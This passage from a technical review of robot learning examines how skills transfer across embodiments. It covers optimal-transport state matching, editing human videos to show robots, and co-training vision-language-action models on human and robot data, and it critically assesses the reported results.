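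*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation Skill Transfer using Latent Space Alignment* (2024) combines several of these ideas. It freezes the demonstrator robot's encoder and decoder, then trains the other robot's networks to match the demonstrator's feature distribution, recover the original input after mapping it from one robot to the other and back, and preserve the dynamics.

### Comparing distances within each domain

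*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) matches states by comparing distances among the demonstrator's states with distances among the learner's, much as someone might match the towns on two unlabelled maps by how far apart they are. Unlike all the methods so far, it neither translates between domains nor maps both into a shared space. It needs one demonstration and no proxy tasks.

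Let $z_i$ be the demonstrator's state and action at step $i$, and $w_j$ the learner's at step $j$. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two trajectories is the square root of

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i,i'}\sum_{j,j'}\big|\,d_E(z_i,z_{i'})-d_L(w_j,w_{j'})\,\big|^2\,\theta_{ij}\,\theta_{i'j'}$$

The weight $\theta_{ij}$ measures how strongly step $i$ matches step $j$, and every step within a trajectory gets the same total weight. The sum is small when the distance between two demonstrator steps is close to the distance between the learner steps they match. The distances $d_E$ and $d_L$ each compare states of a single agent, so the two agents' states may have different numbers of dimensions. The reward for each learner step is minus its share of the sum, and reinforcement learning trains the learner to maximize this reward.

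Someone still has to choose how to measure distance in each domain. Fickinger and colleagues use straight-line distance in both. Another choice could change what counts as a good copy, as with the chess pieces.

Their theorem concerns domains that differ only by an isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation or a reflection. It assumes that isometries between the agents' states and between their actions also preserve the rewards, dynamics and starting positions. Under that assumption, the policy with the smallest Gromov-Wasserstein distance from an optimal demonstrator is isometric to an optimal policy for the learner, but may not be optimal itself.

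The researchers tested three transfers in simulation. In the first, the learner's maze was a reflection of the demonstrator's, as the theorem requires, and the learner found an optimal route. In the second, a pole on a cart learned to swing up by imitating a pendulum. In the third, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah and learned to run forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Both gaits match the distances in the cheetah's demonstration, but only running forwards is optimal.

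*TERRA* (2026) uses a related distance to limit how good any map between two domains can be. Its distance compares the outcomes and rewards of different actions within each domain. If $\varepsilon(\Phi)$ is the error of a map $\Phi$ in preserving outcomes and rewards, then under suitable scaling

$$GW(\mathcal{D}_1,\mathcal{D}_2)\le 2\,\inf_{\Phi}\varepsilon(\Phi)$$

A distance of 0.6 would therefore mean that every map has an error of at least 0.3. If the distance is zero, a perfect map may exist, but the distance doesn't identify it, and several maps may fit equally well.

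### Left or right?

The walker's problem is easier to see in a T-shaped maze. Both agents start at the foot of the T, at (0, 0). The corridor leads up to a junction at (0, 2), where the left arm runs to (−1, 2) and the right arm to (1, 2). Both agents' goal is the end of the left arm. The demonstrator goes up and turns left, and we want to know whether we can use its route to distinguish a learner that turns left from one that turns right.

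| Distance between | Demonstrator | Learner turns left | Learner turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and junction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Junction and end of route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start and end of route | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Comparing actions does not distinguish the two learners either, because "up" is as far from "left" as from "right". Both learners have a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of zero from the demonstrator and receive the same reward, although only one reaches the goal. The theorem still holds, since turning right is isometric to the optimal policy. In the maze that Fickinger and colleagues used, every route isometric to an optimal one was also optimal, so the problem could not arise.

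Dynamics alone don't determine the correct match either. In the five-square corridor, a map that reverses the numbering and swaps "left" and "right" passes the test of Zhang and colleagues perfectly. For the real xArm, the commands were the same in both domains, which rules out such a swap. Matching states by time step doesn't help in the T-shaped maze, because both routes reach the junction and the end at the same steps.

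Fickinger and colleagues note that their distance also ignores the order of events. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such methods must build order into either what they compare, the cost of a match, or the matches they allow. Adding order would distinguish a route from its reverse, but not a left turn from a right turn.

A landmark could break the tie. Suppose a lamp stands at (−1, 0) in both mazes, and someone specifies that the two lamps match. The demonstrator's route and the learner's left-hand route both end 2 units from the lamp. The right-hand route ends 2.83 units away, so it now gets a lower reward. This works only because the lamp is on the goal's side in both mazes. If the learner's goal were on the right and its lamp on the left, the wrong route would get the higher reward.

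An asymmetric proxy task can also show which of the two maps is correct. If both agents have already shown how they reach a charger in the left arm, the mirrored map can be ruled out because it would send one of them to the wrong arm. As with the videos of scooping, more demonstrations of walking to the junction wouldn't help, because even a hundred of them would fit both maps.

The simplest evidence is a reward from the learner's own domain. Fickinger and colleagues tried this in a maze where the agent earned a reward only at the end. With their method and this reward, the learner did about as well as one that had a demonstration from its own domain. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward learned nothing useful. They also suggest running the method with several random seeds to find an optimal policy, but then somebody has to recognise which policy is right.

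### What a few pairs add

Recent work suggests that geometry can produce a rough match and that a few labelled pairs can improve it considerably. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) tests this outside robotics, on embeddings from networks trained separately on different kinds of data. Across seven vision models, three language models and four datasets, its method recovered the coarse structure of the match between images and text without any pairs. The quality of the match depended strongly on how similar the two geometries were. Adding very few pairs made the method much more data-efficient, and it beat existing methods by large margins when pairs were scarce. Images and captions often show or describe the same things, so their geometries may be more alike than those of a hand's postures and a gripper's.

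*LACE* (2026) matches body parts instead of whole states. It trains on images of human and robot hands with labelled keypoints, using a loss that aligns the features of corresponding keypoints visible in both images. The hands don't have to be in the same pose or filmed at the same time. The robot's keypoints can be computed from its joint angles, and the human keypoints come from existing annotated datasets. A person must still decide which parts correspond. This correspondence can prevent a thumb from matching a little finger, but it doesn't determine which robot posture would achieve the same result as a given human posture.

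In *BATCH*, Liu and Song tested matches from temporal cycle-consistency on real manipulation tasks. A policy trained on the aligned data handled new task configurations better than one trained on unaligned data. The matches are therefore useful in practice even if they aren't exact, though the training also requires robot data.

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) compares unpaired, task-paired and trajectory-paired demonstrations from different robots, using the same amount of data for each. Unpaired demonstrations share only a task label. Task-paired demonstrations also share the objects, starting positions and goals. Trajectory-paired demonstrations share all of these and follow the same strategy. Trajectory pairs that covered a wide range of conditions worked best for adapting to a new robot from a few examples.

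In simulation, the researchers find these pairs by using dynamic time warping to select demonstrations in which the objects move along similar paths. This suits two robots that both carry pens one at a time. A hand that scoops up all five pens and a gripper that moves them one at a time would rarely produce such a pair, even though both fill the cup.

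## Can human videos be edited to show a robot?

Recordings of a human hand and a robot gripper rarely match, but software can create the missing robot images by editing a video of a person. It paints out the person's arm and puts a robot in its place, so each human frame is paired with a robot image of the same moment in the task.

### Translating whole images

Early methods learned the whole conversion from data. *Imitation from Observation* (Liu, Gupta, Abbeel and Levine, 2018) translated raw demonstration video into the learner's context and built a reward from the result. *AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) turned frames of a human demonstration into images of the robot using CycleGAN, which learns by translating images to another domain and back. The robot learned to reach these images as sub-goals, one stage at a time, through reinforcement learning with some feedback from a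 person. It learned to make coffee and to retrieve a cup. On one of the two tasks, it outperformed a policy cloned from demonstrations in which an operator steered the robot.

The translated images must look like real robot images and must translate back to the original human images, but neither requirement guarantees that the translation preserves the state of the task. Suppose the cup is full in 80 per cent of the human frames but in only 20 per cent of the robot frames. A translator whose output exactly matched the distribution of robot images would have to show an empty cup for at least three-quarters of the human frames with a full one. The requirement to translate back discourages this, but faint traces in the pixels could still encode which cups were originally full. The same imbalance causes problems for domain confusion.

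Some human frames also have no robot counterpart. Suppose a person scoops up five pens at once, but the robot's images never show a gripper holding that many. The translated image may have to leave out some of the pens to look convincing.

### Removing the arm and drawing a robot

Newer methods leave most of the image alone and replace only the person. Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025), in *Phantom*, train robot policies on human video alone, filmed with a camera that also measures depth. Their pipeline has five steps:

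1. **Estimate the hand's pose.** A network called HaMeR reconstructs the hand as 21 keypoints and a mesh of 778 points. It captures the hand's shape well but misjudges its position in space, so the researchers move the mesh until it fits the depth measurements.
2. **Convert it to a gripper pose.** The gripper goes midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the distance between the tips sets how far it opens. A plane through the keypoints of both fingers gives its orientation.
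3. **Remove the arm.** One program outlines the arm, and another fills the hole with a plausible background, which is called inpainting.
4. **Draw the robot.** A simulator renders a virtual robot with its gripper in the computed pose. Depth data show which parts of it should be hidden behind objects.
5. **Train a policy.** The policy learns by imitation from the edited images and the computed gripper poses.

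If $x^{\text{th}}_t$ and $x^{\text{in}}_t$ are the positions of the two fingertips in frame $t$, the gripper's position $p_t$ and opening $g_t$ are

$$p_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^{\text{th}}_t+x^{\text{in}}_t\big), \qquad g_t\propto\|x^{\text{th}}_t-x^{\text{in}}_t\|$$

The action for each frame is the gripper pose in the next frame. Pose estimation and conversion supply the actions that human video lacks, while inpainting and rendering make the video look like robot footage. When the real robot runs the policy, the researchers draw the virtual robot over it in every camera image, so the arm looks the same as in training.

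The estimated pose determines both the action and where the robot appears in the picture, so the two agree even when the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is two centimetres too high, the edited video shows a gripper closing above a pen, and the pen rising anyway. A policy trained on enough such frames would learn to close the real gripper above the object and fail to grasp it.

Lepert and colleagues compared several ways of editing the images, testing each on a Franka arm. They used roughly 300 human videos per task and no robot demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts.

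| Task | Arm inpainted, robot drawn | Arm blacked out, robot drawn | Arm blacked out, red line drawn | Unedited video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a book in a container | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Tie a rope to a cleat | 64% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn a box onto a new face | 72% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least one of six pieces | 80% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least five of six pieces | 40% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

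The zeros for unedited video are strong evidence that the appearance gap alone can make a policy fail if it was never trained on images of a robot. The zeros for the red line are weaker evidence against EgoMimic, the method that edit comes from, because EgoMimic also trains on robot data and Lepert and colleagues tested only its image edit.

Blacking out the arm worked about as well as inpainting it, as long as the test images had a similar black patch. Adding that patch required another network to predict where a human arm would be, and lengthened each attempt by 73 per cent on average. Consistency between training and test images mattered more than realism. In a separate sweeping test with a Kinova arm, success was 84 per cent with high-quality inpainting and 76 per cent with a crude method that left visible smears. It fell to 60 per cent when the arm was blacked out in training but no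 patch was added at test time.

For that test, the researchers had filmed 950 demonstrations in many places, none of them the lounge where the robot swept. The robot also succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts on an outdoor lawn and 64 per cent on an unfamiliar surface in the lounge. A policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations from a single scene succeeded 88 per cent of the time there and never in a new scene. Adding the edited human videos to the training data raised its success in the new scene to 80 per cent.

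An edited human demonstration seems to be somewhat less useful than a robot demonstration. For sweeping in one scene, a policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, and one trained on 100 edited human demonstrations succeeded in 64 per cent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test with 25 attempts per policy could easily miss a real difference of that size. With 300 human demonstrations, success rose to 84 per cent.

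### Footage that nobody filmed for robots

The people in *Phantom*'s videos performed for the camera. *Masquerade* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) applies the same kind of editing to Epic Kitchens, a collection of first-person videos of people cooking and cleaning at home. These videos have no depth measurements, so the estimated hand positions are too inaccurate in three dimensions to use as robot actions. *Masquerade* uses only the hands' positions in the image, and gets the actions from 50 robot demonstrations per task.

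An image encoder $f$ first learns from 675,000 edited frames to predict where the drawn grippers will go next. It then continues this exercise while the policy trains on robot data:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|h(f(x,z))-u_{t:t+H}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\pi(f(y))-a\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is an edited human frame and $z$ is a text description of the activity. A small network $h$ predicts $u_{t:t+H}$, the path of the grippers in the image over the next $H$ steps. Because the camera on the person's head moves, the researchers convert the future gripper positions into the view of the current frame. In the second term, $y$ is a robot image, $a$ is the robot's recorded action and $\pi$ is the policy.

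They tested the policies on three two-armed tasks: stacking pots, scraping a potato into a pot and sweeping chillies into a bowl. They ran 30 attempts at each task, spread over three kitchen scenes that were absent from the robot demonstrations. The average score was 74 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for policies that used existing image encoders. A robot earned a third of the score for each of a task's three stages, so unfinished attempts could also add to the average.

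The existing encoders were trained on different images, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editing. A better test used the same human videos and training but didn't draw the robot. In one new scene, with 25 attempts per task, performance was much worse. It was also much worse when the encoder stopped training on edited video once policy training began.

More edited video also improved the results. On the pot task, the score was 2 per cent without edited video in this last phase, 26 per cent with a tenth of it, 47 per cent with half and 68 per cent with all of it. Lepert and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, but going from half the video to all of it added 21 percentage points, as much as the fivefold increase from a tenth to half. Four results are too few to establish a curve, but they suggest that more video would have raised the score further.

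In *H2R*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use edited video only to pre-train the image encoder, and their gains are smaller. They trained encoders on about a million frames, with and without the edits, and then trained policies on robot demonstrations. Editing raised average success by 1.3 to 10.2 percentage points across four simulated benchmarks. On real robots with grippers, a dexterous hand or two arms, the gains were 3.3 to 23.3 points, with 20 attempts per task. On a platform with three tasks, a gain of 3.3 points is two more successes in 60 attempts.

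Lepert and colleagues argue that H2R gains less because it stops using the edited video after pre-training. This fits their own results, which got worse when they did the same. The tests also differed, since objects in H2R's real-robot trials started in the same regions as in the demonstrations, while the trials in *Masquerade* took place in new scenes, where varied human footage should help most.

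### Recolouring the hand

Drawing a robot may be unnecessary when some robot demonstrations are available. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) leaves the hand in the picture and paints its reconstructed mesh in random colours, so the network has to rely on the hand's shape and pose rather than its skin colour and texture. The policy trains on these images together with a small amount of robot data. It has a shared core, with separate input and output layers for the human and the robot.

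The researchers used a home robot system that costs less than $300 to build. For each task they recorded 100 human videos, which took 8 to 15 minutes, and 20 robot demonstrations. The table gives average scores over 10 attempts, with half a point for each of two stages.

| Training data | Pick and place | Open and close a drawer | Stack blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robot demonstrations only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
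| Full method | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Without recolouring | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only thumb and index finger recoloured | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Without converting hand motion to gripper motion | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Recolouring helped more than converting the motion, though both helped. The drawer task depended least on the conversion, and Zhang and colleagues report that conversion matters most when a task needs precise rotation of the hand. Painting only the two fingers that correspond to the gripper's jaws was no better than leaving the hand alone, so the rest of the hand must have been enough to distinguish human video from robot video. Ten attempts per task are few, but the gap between 0.40 and 0.90 or 1.00 is large. The experiment doesn't compare recolouring with a drawn robot, and the policy started from a large pre-trained robot model. Without that model's pre-trained action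 component, the full method's average fell from 0.87 to 0.53.

### Generating the robot's video

A rendered robot often looks pasted on, with the wrong lighting or in front of objects that should hide it. Video generators can produce more natural images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Embodiment Gap*, train one to combine two codes. The task code $z_{\text{task}}$ summarises a text description, the movement of the hand and the movement of the objects, while the body code $z_{\text{body}}$ summarises a still image of the hand or end-effector. During training, the generator reconstructs each video from its own two codes, so it needs no matching videos of people and robots. The loss is

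$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1\, I(z_{\text{task}};z_{\text{body}})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same task}}+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same body}}$$

The first term measures reconstruction. The second is the mutual information between the codes, which training reduces by minimising an estimated upper bound. The last two make task codes similar across videos of the same task, and body codes similar across images of the same body. To edit a human video, the generator combines the video's task code with a robot's body code.

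The task code can still contain information about the demonstrator's body even if the codes are statistically independent, because its inputs include the position, rotation and grip of the hand in every frame. Given a video of a scoop, the generator would therefore probably draw a gripper that follows the path of the scoop.

Li and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. Their method scored 1,470, compared with 1,576 for the unmodified generator and 1,948 for Phantom's editing (lower is better). The unmodified generator often drew a humanoid hand instead of the requested robot, but still scored better on some measures of image quality and consistency. A video can therefore score well on those measures even if it shows the wrong body.

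They also trained a simulated humanoid to grasp a can. Their method's total prediction error on held-out robot trajectories was 0.189, compared with 0.201 for a method that aligns human and robot data directly. This six per cent reduction is weak evidence of better grasping, because a small error at the moment of contact can matter more than many earlier errors.

Tang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer*, reduce the human video to a few moving points before generating anything. Their method, TrajSkill, first computes optical flow, the displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next. It then picks points from a grid $C$ with probability proportional to their movement at the start of the video, and follows them through time:

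$$P(x)=\frac{\|F_0(x)\|}{\sum_{x'\in C}\|F_0(x')\|}, \qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+F_t(x_t)$$

where $F_t(x)$ is the flow at point $x$ in frame $t$. A video generator receives these tracks, a text instruction and an image of the robot's scene, and produces a video of the robot moving along similar paths. A separate policy turns that video into commands, using the robot's current camera image and state.

The tracks contain no skin, sleeves or fingers, but they can still record how the demonstrator's body moved. A point that doesn't move at the start is never selected, so if the hand is reaching for pens that lie still, all the tracks start on the person. Tang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the tracks eliminate the embodiment gap.

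On simulated robot-arm tasks, TrajSkill succeeded 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for the best competing method. Guided by human videos, a real Franka arm picked up a banana in 90.9 per cent of attempts and placed it in a basket in 81.8 per cent, compared with 81.8 and 72.7 per cent for a standard imitation policy. The real-robot percentages are all multiples of one-eleventh, so if each method had 11 attempts, the two differed by one attempt at each stage. The paper also includes generated videos of a robot moving a kettle, switching on a light and opening a cabinet in sequence, but they don't test whether the robot can perform these actions.

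### Translating the learner instead

XIPER runs the translation in the opposite direction, from the learner's images to the expert's domain. With $T$ as the translator and $p_\theta$ as the video model of expert behaviour, Yang and colleagues define the reward as

$$r_t=\ln p_\theta\big(T(o_t)\mid T(o_{t-k}),\ldots,T(o_{t-1})\big)+\beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

where $o_t$ is the learner's image, $k$ is 16 frames and $r_t^{\text{expl}}$ is a bonus for exploring. Without the bonus, some tasks improved but others, such as making a cheetah-like robot run, got much worse.

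Every frame that this reward scores comes from a movement the learner has made, so the resulting policy is always executable, whereas actions taken from an edited human video may not be. The reward can still favour the demonstrator's way of moving. In the pen example, the translator would turn a gripper carrying one pen into a hand carrying one pen. If the expert always scooped all five, the video model would probably assign that image a low likelihood, and therefore a low reward. A slower learner could also lose reward, because the model predicts each frame at the expert's pace.

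The quality of the translation matters most when success depends on small details. In tests, a mediocre translator was good enough for some running tasks, but the agent completely failed to learn to balance a pole with one. This makes sense because a pole a few degrees off vertical looks almost the same as a balanced one. Using no translator worked reasonably well when only the agent's colour changed, but poorly when its body was thicker.

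Yang and colleagues also applied the reward to recordings of a real arm, using expert videos from a simulator. The translator removed cables and other hardware from the images, and the reward roughly tracked the true reward. They did not train a policy on the real arm, so they did not test what happens when training leads a policy toward images that the translator gets wrong.

### A plausible picture and a possible movement

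Edited video can be useful for training robots even if it doesn't look realistic. Phantom's editing had the worst realism score in the comparison by Li, Yang and colleagues, yet policies trained on such edits tied ropes and stacked cups on a real robot. H2R checks image quality with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a caption. Original frames scored 28.0 with captions about a human, and edited frames scored 29.8 with captions about a robotic arm. This check is also a weak measure of usefulness, because an edited frame can fit its caption well even if the gripper's jaws miss the object.

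Hand-pose estimates are least reliable during a grasp, when the robot most needs them, because the object and other fingers hide parts of the hand. Lepert and colleagues limit the finger joints to anatomically possible movements, which prevents the strangest errors but can't recover contacts hidden from the camera. For the kitchen videos, they discard frames with fast movements or heavy occlusion. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer quick or awkward grasps in the training data.

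The edited videos don't record force. Fingers are the same distance apart whether they rest on a pen or squeeze it, so the formula for the gripper's opening gives the same command in both cases. A gripper that closes exactly to the width of the pen would touch it without holding it. *Phantom* works around this by setting the smallest fifth of the openings in each demonstration to fully closed. This is sensible for a book or a cup, but it could crush something soft. Rubber pads also grip differently from skin, so the same motion may move the object differently.

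A renderer can draw a robot in positions that its real arm can't reach, so *Masquerade* filters out frames that break the arm's limits. Even a reachable gripper pose may be unusable, because the robot's wrist and forearm take up different space from a person's and may hit something the person avoided. Lepert and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method works only when the robot can follow the same strategy as the human.

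For that reason, the people filmed for *Phantom* imitated a two-jawed gripper by picking things up only between thumb and index finger. If they had scooped up five pens, the pipeline would have drawn a gripper between the thumb and index finger, with a cluster of pens rising around it. Better inpainting would make the video look more realistic, but the gripper still couldn't lift the pens that way.

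## Does training on many bodies close the gap by itself?

Most of the methods so far give the learner explicit help in relating one body to another, such as a penalty on its features, a learned map or an edited image. A more recent claim is that a large enough policy doesn't need this help. Many large robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movement commands. Developers already train them on robots with different arms and grippers, so they could treat a person as one more body in the training data.

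The rival claim is that a network will learn about people and robots separately unless something in its training connects them. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *See Once, Then Act* that the latent actions of different embodiments typically end up in separate parts of the latent space, and add a cycle-consistency loss to unify them.

Both sides start from co-training, which means training one policy on human and robot data together. If $\mathcal{D}_H$ and $\mathcal{D}_R$ are the two datasets, $f$ turns an observation $o$ into features and $\pi$ turns features into an action, the loss is

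$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{co-train}}=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_H\cup\mathcal{D}_R}\big[\ell\big(\pi(f(o)),\,a\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error in the predicted action. Nothing in this loss requires a hand and a gripper to have similar features. The network could recognise the body first and then use one rule for people and another for robots, in which case the human data would teach the robot very little. The disagreement is about whether enough varied robot experience makes a shared rule easier to learn than two separate ones.

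### A person as one more robot

The main evidence for the first claim comes from Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study by Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech. They recorded 14 hours of people performing four tasks while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the movement of the head camera and the positions of keypoints on the hands. The researchers computed a pose for each hand from the palm, middle finger and ring finger. They used the change relative to the current pose as the action, as they did for the robot's end-effectors. They didn't estimate a gripper command from the hand, so the policy learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

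They then fine-tuned π0.5, an existing VLA, on an equal mix of human data for a new situation and robot data for the most similar familiar task. The policy learned to predict movements and short text descriptions of the current step, with the same losses for human and robot data.

| Task | What only the human data covered | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
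| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is a score for correctly placed objects, and the fourth is sorting accuracy. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts. By a rough calculation, the gain on the spice task is about three or four standard errors and the gain on the dresser about two, so the dresser result is less certain.

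To find out where the gains come from, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points. One was the vision-language model on which the policy is built, with no robot pretraining. Four were pretrained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the available scene-task combinations, all recorded on the same types of robot as in the tests. The last added data from many other robots. From each starting point, they trained one policy with the human data and one without, and measured the benefit of the human data as the difference in performance between the two.

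Human data brought no benefit at 0 or 25 per cent. The benefit was substantial at 75 and 100 per cent, and larger still with the other robots included. On the dresser, human data brought no gain up to 50 per cent and may have done harm, but after that the gain grew with each step. The egg task shows most clearly that better pretraining alone doesn't explain the results. Performance soon levelled off without human data, because no robot had ever sorted eggs, but kept rising with it as the pretraining became more varied.

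The researchers also plotted the policy's internal features with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. With no robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse, even though every policy had the same fine-tuning.

### What "no explicit alignment" leaves in

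Kareer and colleagues describe their method as having no explicit alignment, and it has no alignment loss, but they did a good deal of aligning by hand. They chose an action format that both bodies could share, put cameras on people's wrists to mimic the robot's, and asked people to keep their hands in view and repeat each task in separate episodes, as robot operators do. The wrist cameras helped on two of the four tasks. The network still had to bridge the difference in appearance and the remaining difference in movement by itself.

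The design doesn't separate the variety of the data from its quantity. A policy pretrained on a quarter of the scenes and tasks was presumably also trained on fewer hours of robot data, and the researchers credit the size and diversity of the data together. The t-SNE plots show that overlapping features and better transfer occur together, but not that one causes the other. Testing for causation would require changing the overlap while keeping the pretraining fixed.

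The study doesn't test a policy with the same pretraining and an added alignment loss. It therefore shows that human data can help without such a loss, but not whether adding one would help further.

The evidence better supports the idea that a person is just another body. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a comparable amount of data from the target robot. The table-clearing task also had 400 demonstrations from a UR5, a different robot arm. Both the UR5 data and the human data improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the target robot. On this task at least, human data transferred to the target robot much as data from another robot did.

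### Adding an alignment loss

*EgoMimic* (2024), an early system for co-training on first-person human data, reduces the differences between the human and robot bodies mostly before the data reaches the network. People wear Project Aria glasses, which record what they see and how they move, and the robot has two arms designed to move like human arms. The system masks the arms in the images and normalises the human and robot movement data. One network output predicts hand or end-effector pose for both bodies, and a second predicts joint positions for the robot only.

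*EgoBridge* keeps much of this setup and puts a pair of the same glasses on the robot, at about the position of human eyes. One network processes the main camera's images for both bodies, and the later layers are also shared. The robot's wrist cameras have their own input network, and actions and body readings are normalised separately for each embodiment. *EgoBridge* also adds the optimal-transport loss, which is meant to give human and robot frames similar features when the two are moving alike.

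The method needs to know which movements are alike, although nobody has labelled them. For each robot sample $j$ in a training batch, it uses dynamic time warping to find the human sample $i^*(j)$ with the most similar movement. It then makes that pair cheap to match:

$$\tilde C_{ij}=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\|f(o_i^H)-f(o_j^R)\|^2 & \text{if } i=i^*(j)\\ \|f(o_i^H)-f(o_j^R)\|^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

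with $\lambda$ much smaller than 1. Time warping matters because people may be two or three times as fast as an operated robot.

In the most demanding test, the robot had to pick up a toy, put it in an open drawer in an array of 24 small drawers, and close the drawer. The robot data covered three quarters of the array, and the human data covered all of it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot completed every stage.

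| Training | Drawers in the robot data | Drawers only in the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47% | 33% |
| Matching features without regard to movement | 33% | 17% |
| Pairing movements without time warping | 14% | 17% |
| Plain co-training | 22% | 0% |

Neither plain co-training nor *EgoMimic* ever transferred the new motion to the robot, so masking the arms and sharing an output were not enough here. Pairing movements without time warping did worse than plain co-training on the familiar drawers, which suggests that aligning the wrong moments can do more harm than aligning none. But the last column covers only 12 attempts per method, two per drawer, so 33 and 17 per cent mean four and two successes.

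Some of the other gains are equally small. When scooping coffee into a familiar container, *EgoBridge* succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts, *EgoMimic* in 9 and plain co-training in 8. The difference was larger in a new scene with a new container, where *EgoBridge* succeeded four times and the other two never did. It was largest for folding a shirt, where *EgoBridge* succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts and the others in 6 each.

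### Aligning clips and aligning robots

Liu and Song use their matched human and robot clips in two ways. Half of the training steps are ordinary co-training, in which the model predicts future video and actions for each body separately. In the other half, the model is given the human clip and predicts the matching robot video. It gets only a coarse summary of the robot's starting scene, so it has to rely on the human clip to predict what happens next.

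The test tasks were putting objects in a container and putting a cup on a saucer, in settings that only the human data covered. The method's average relative gain was 45 per cent over co-training alone and 138 per cent over a policy trained only on robot data. Performance was lower when the clips were paired randomly, which shows that good pairs work better than bad ones. That comparison doesn't measure how much pairing adds to plain co-training, because the random version was still trained to predict robot video from unrelated human clips. The 45 per cent gain is a better measure, but it includes the effect of the additional video prediction as well as the pairing.

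The pairs didn't need to be very accurate. Depending on the task and setting, 58 to 72 per cent of matched frames showed the same phase of the task. Liu and Song expect the method to struggle when a person and a robot use different strategies, as with the scooped pens, or do the steps in a different order.

*UniLatent* (2026) avoids uncertain pairs by working only with robots. A simulator can put two robot arms in the same scene with their grippers in the same pose, and the researchers rendered about 100,000 such pairs of images. They freeze the image encoder $E_T$ of the target robot and train a second encoder $E_S$ for the source robot to minimise

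$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\big\|E_S(o^S)-E_T(o^T)\big\|^2$$

A policy trained on the source robot's encoded demonstrations can then run on the target robot.

The policies learned three simulated tasks from demonstrations by a Franka arm and were tested on two other arms without further training. Average success across the six combinations of task and arm was 76.0 per cent with alignment, and 11.8 per cent when both robots used the same frozen encoder, DINOv2, without alignment. On real robots, the aligned policy succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task from the new arm. A policy trained only on those demonstrations succeeded in 11.

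These arms all have seven joints and two-jawed grippers and accept the same commands, so the low score without alignment shows how much a change in appearance can disrupt a policy. However, *UniLatent* doesn't compare its method with co-training. The unaligned policy's training data didn't include any other robot performing a task, so its failure is weak evidence of how a policy trained on many robots would perform. The method also can't be applied directly to people, because a hand and a gripper have no obvious set of matching poses to render.

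### Does more human video help?

Kareer and colleagues varied the robot data and used only a few hours of human data per task. Several groups have since varied the amount of human data instead. *EgoScale* (2026) trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that the error in predicting human actions fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. *Motus2* (2026) reports a similar trend for stereo video over 2,000 to 20,000 hours. These curves measure how well a model predicts what people do, which could improve without helping a robot. *EgoScale* found that real-robot performance improved along with its curve, but according to NVIDIA, its recipe combines large-scale human pretraining with a small amount of aligned human and robot data afterward.

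The largest training run so far is for DYNA-2, a commercial model that Dyna Robotics says it pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, an outside account of the company's results, the score on 14 tasks after additional robot training was 20 per cent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 per cent with 10,000, 45 per cent with 100,000 and 53 per cent with a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the score stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 per cent at a million. These are the company's own figures, so they deserve more caution than results that others can reproduce.

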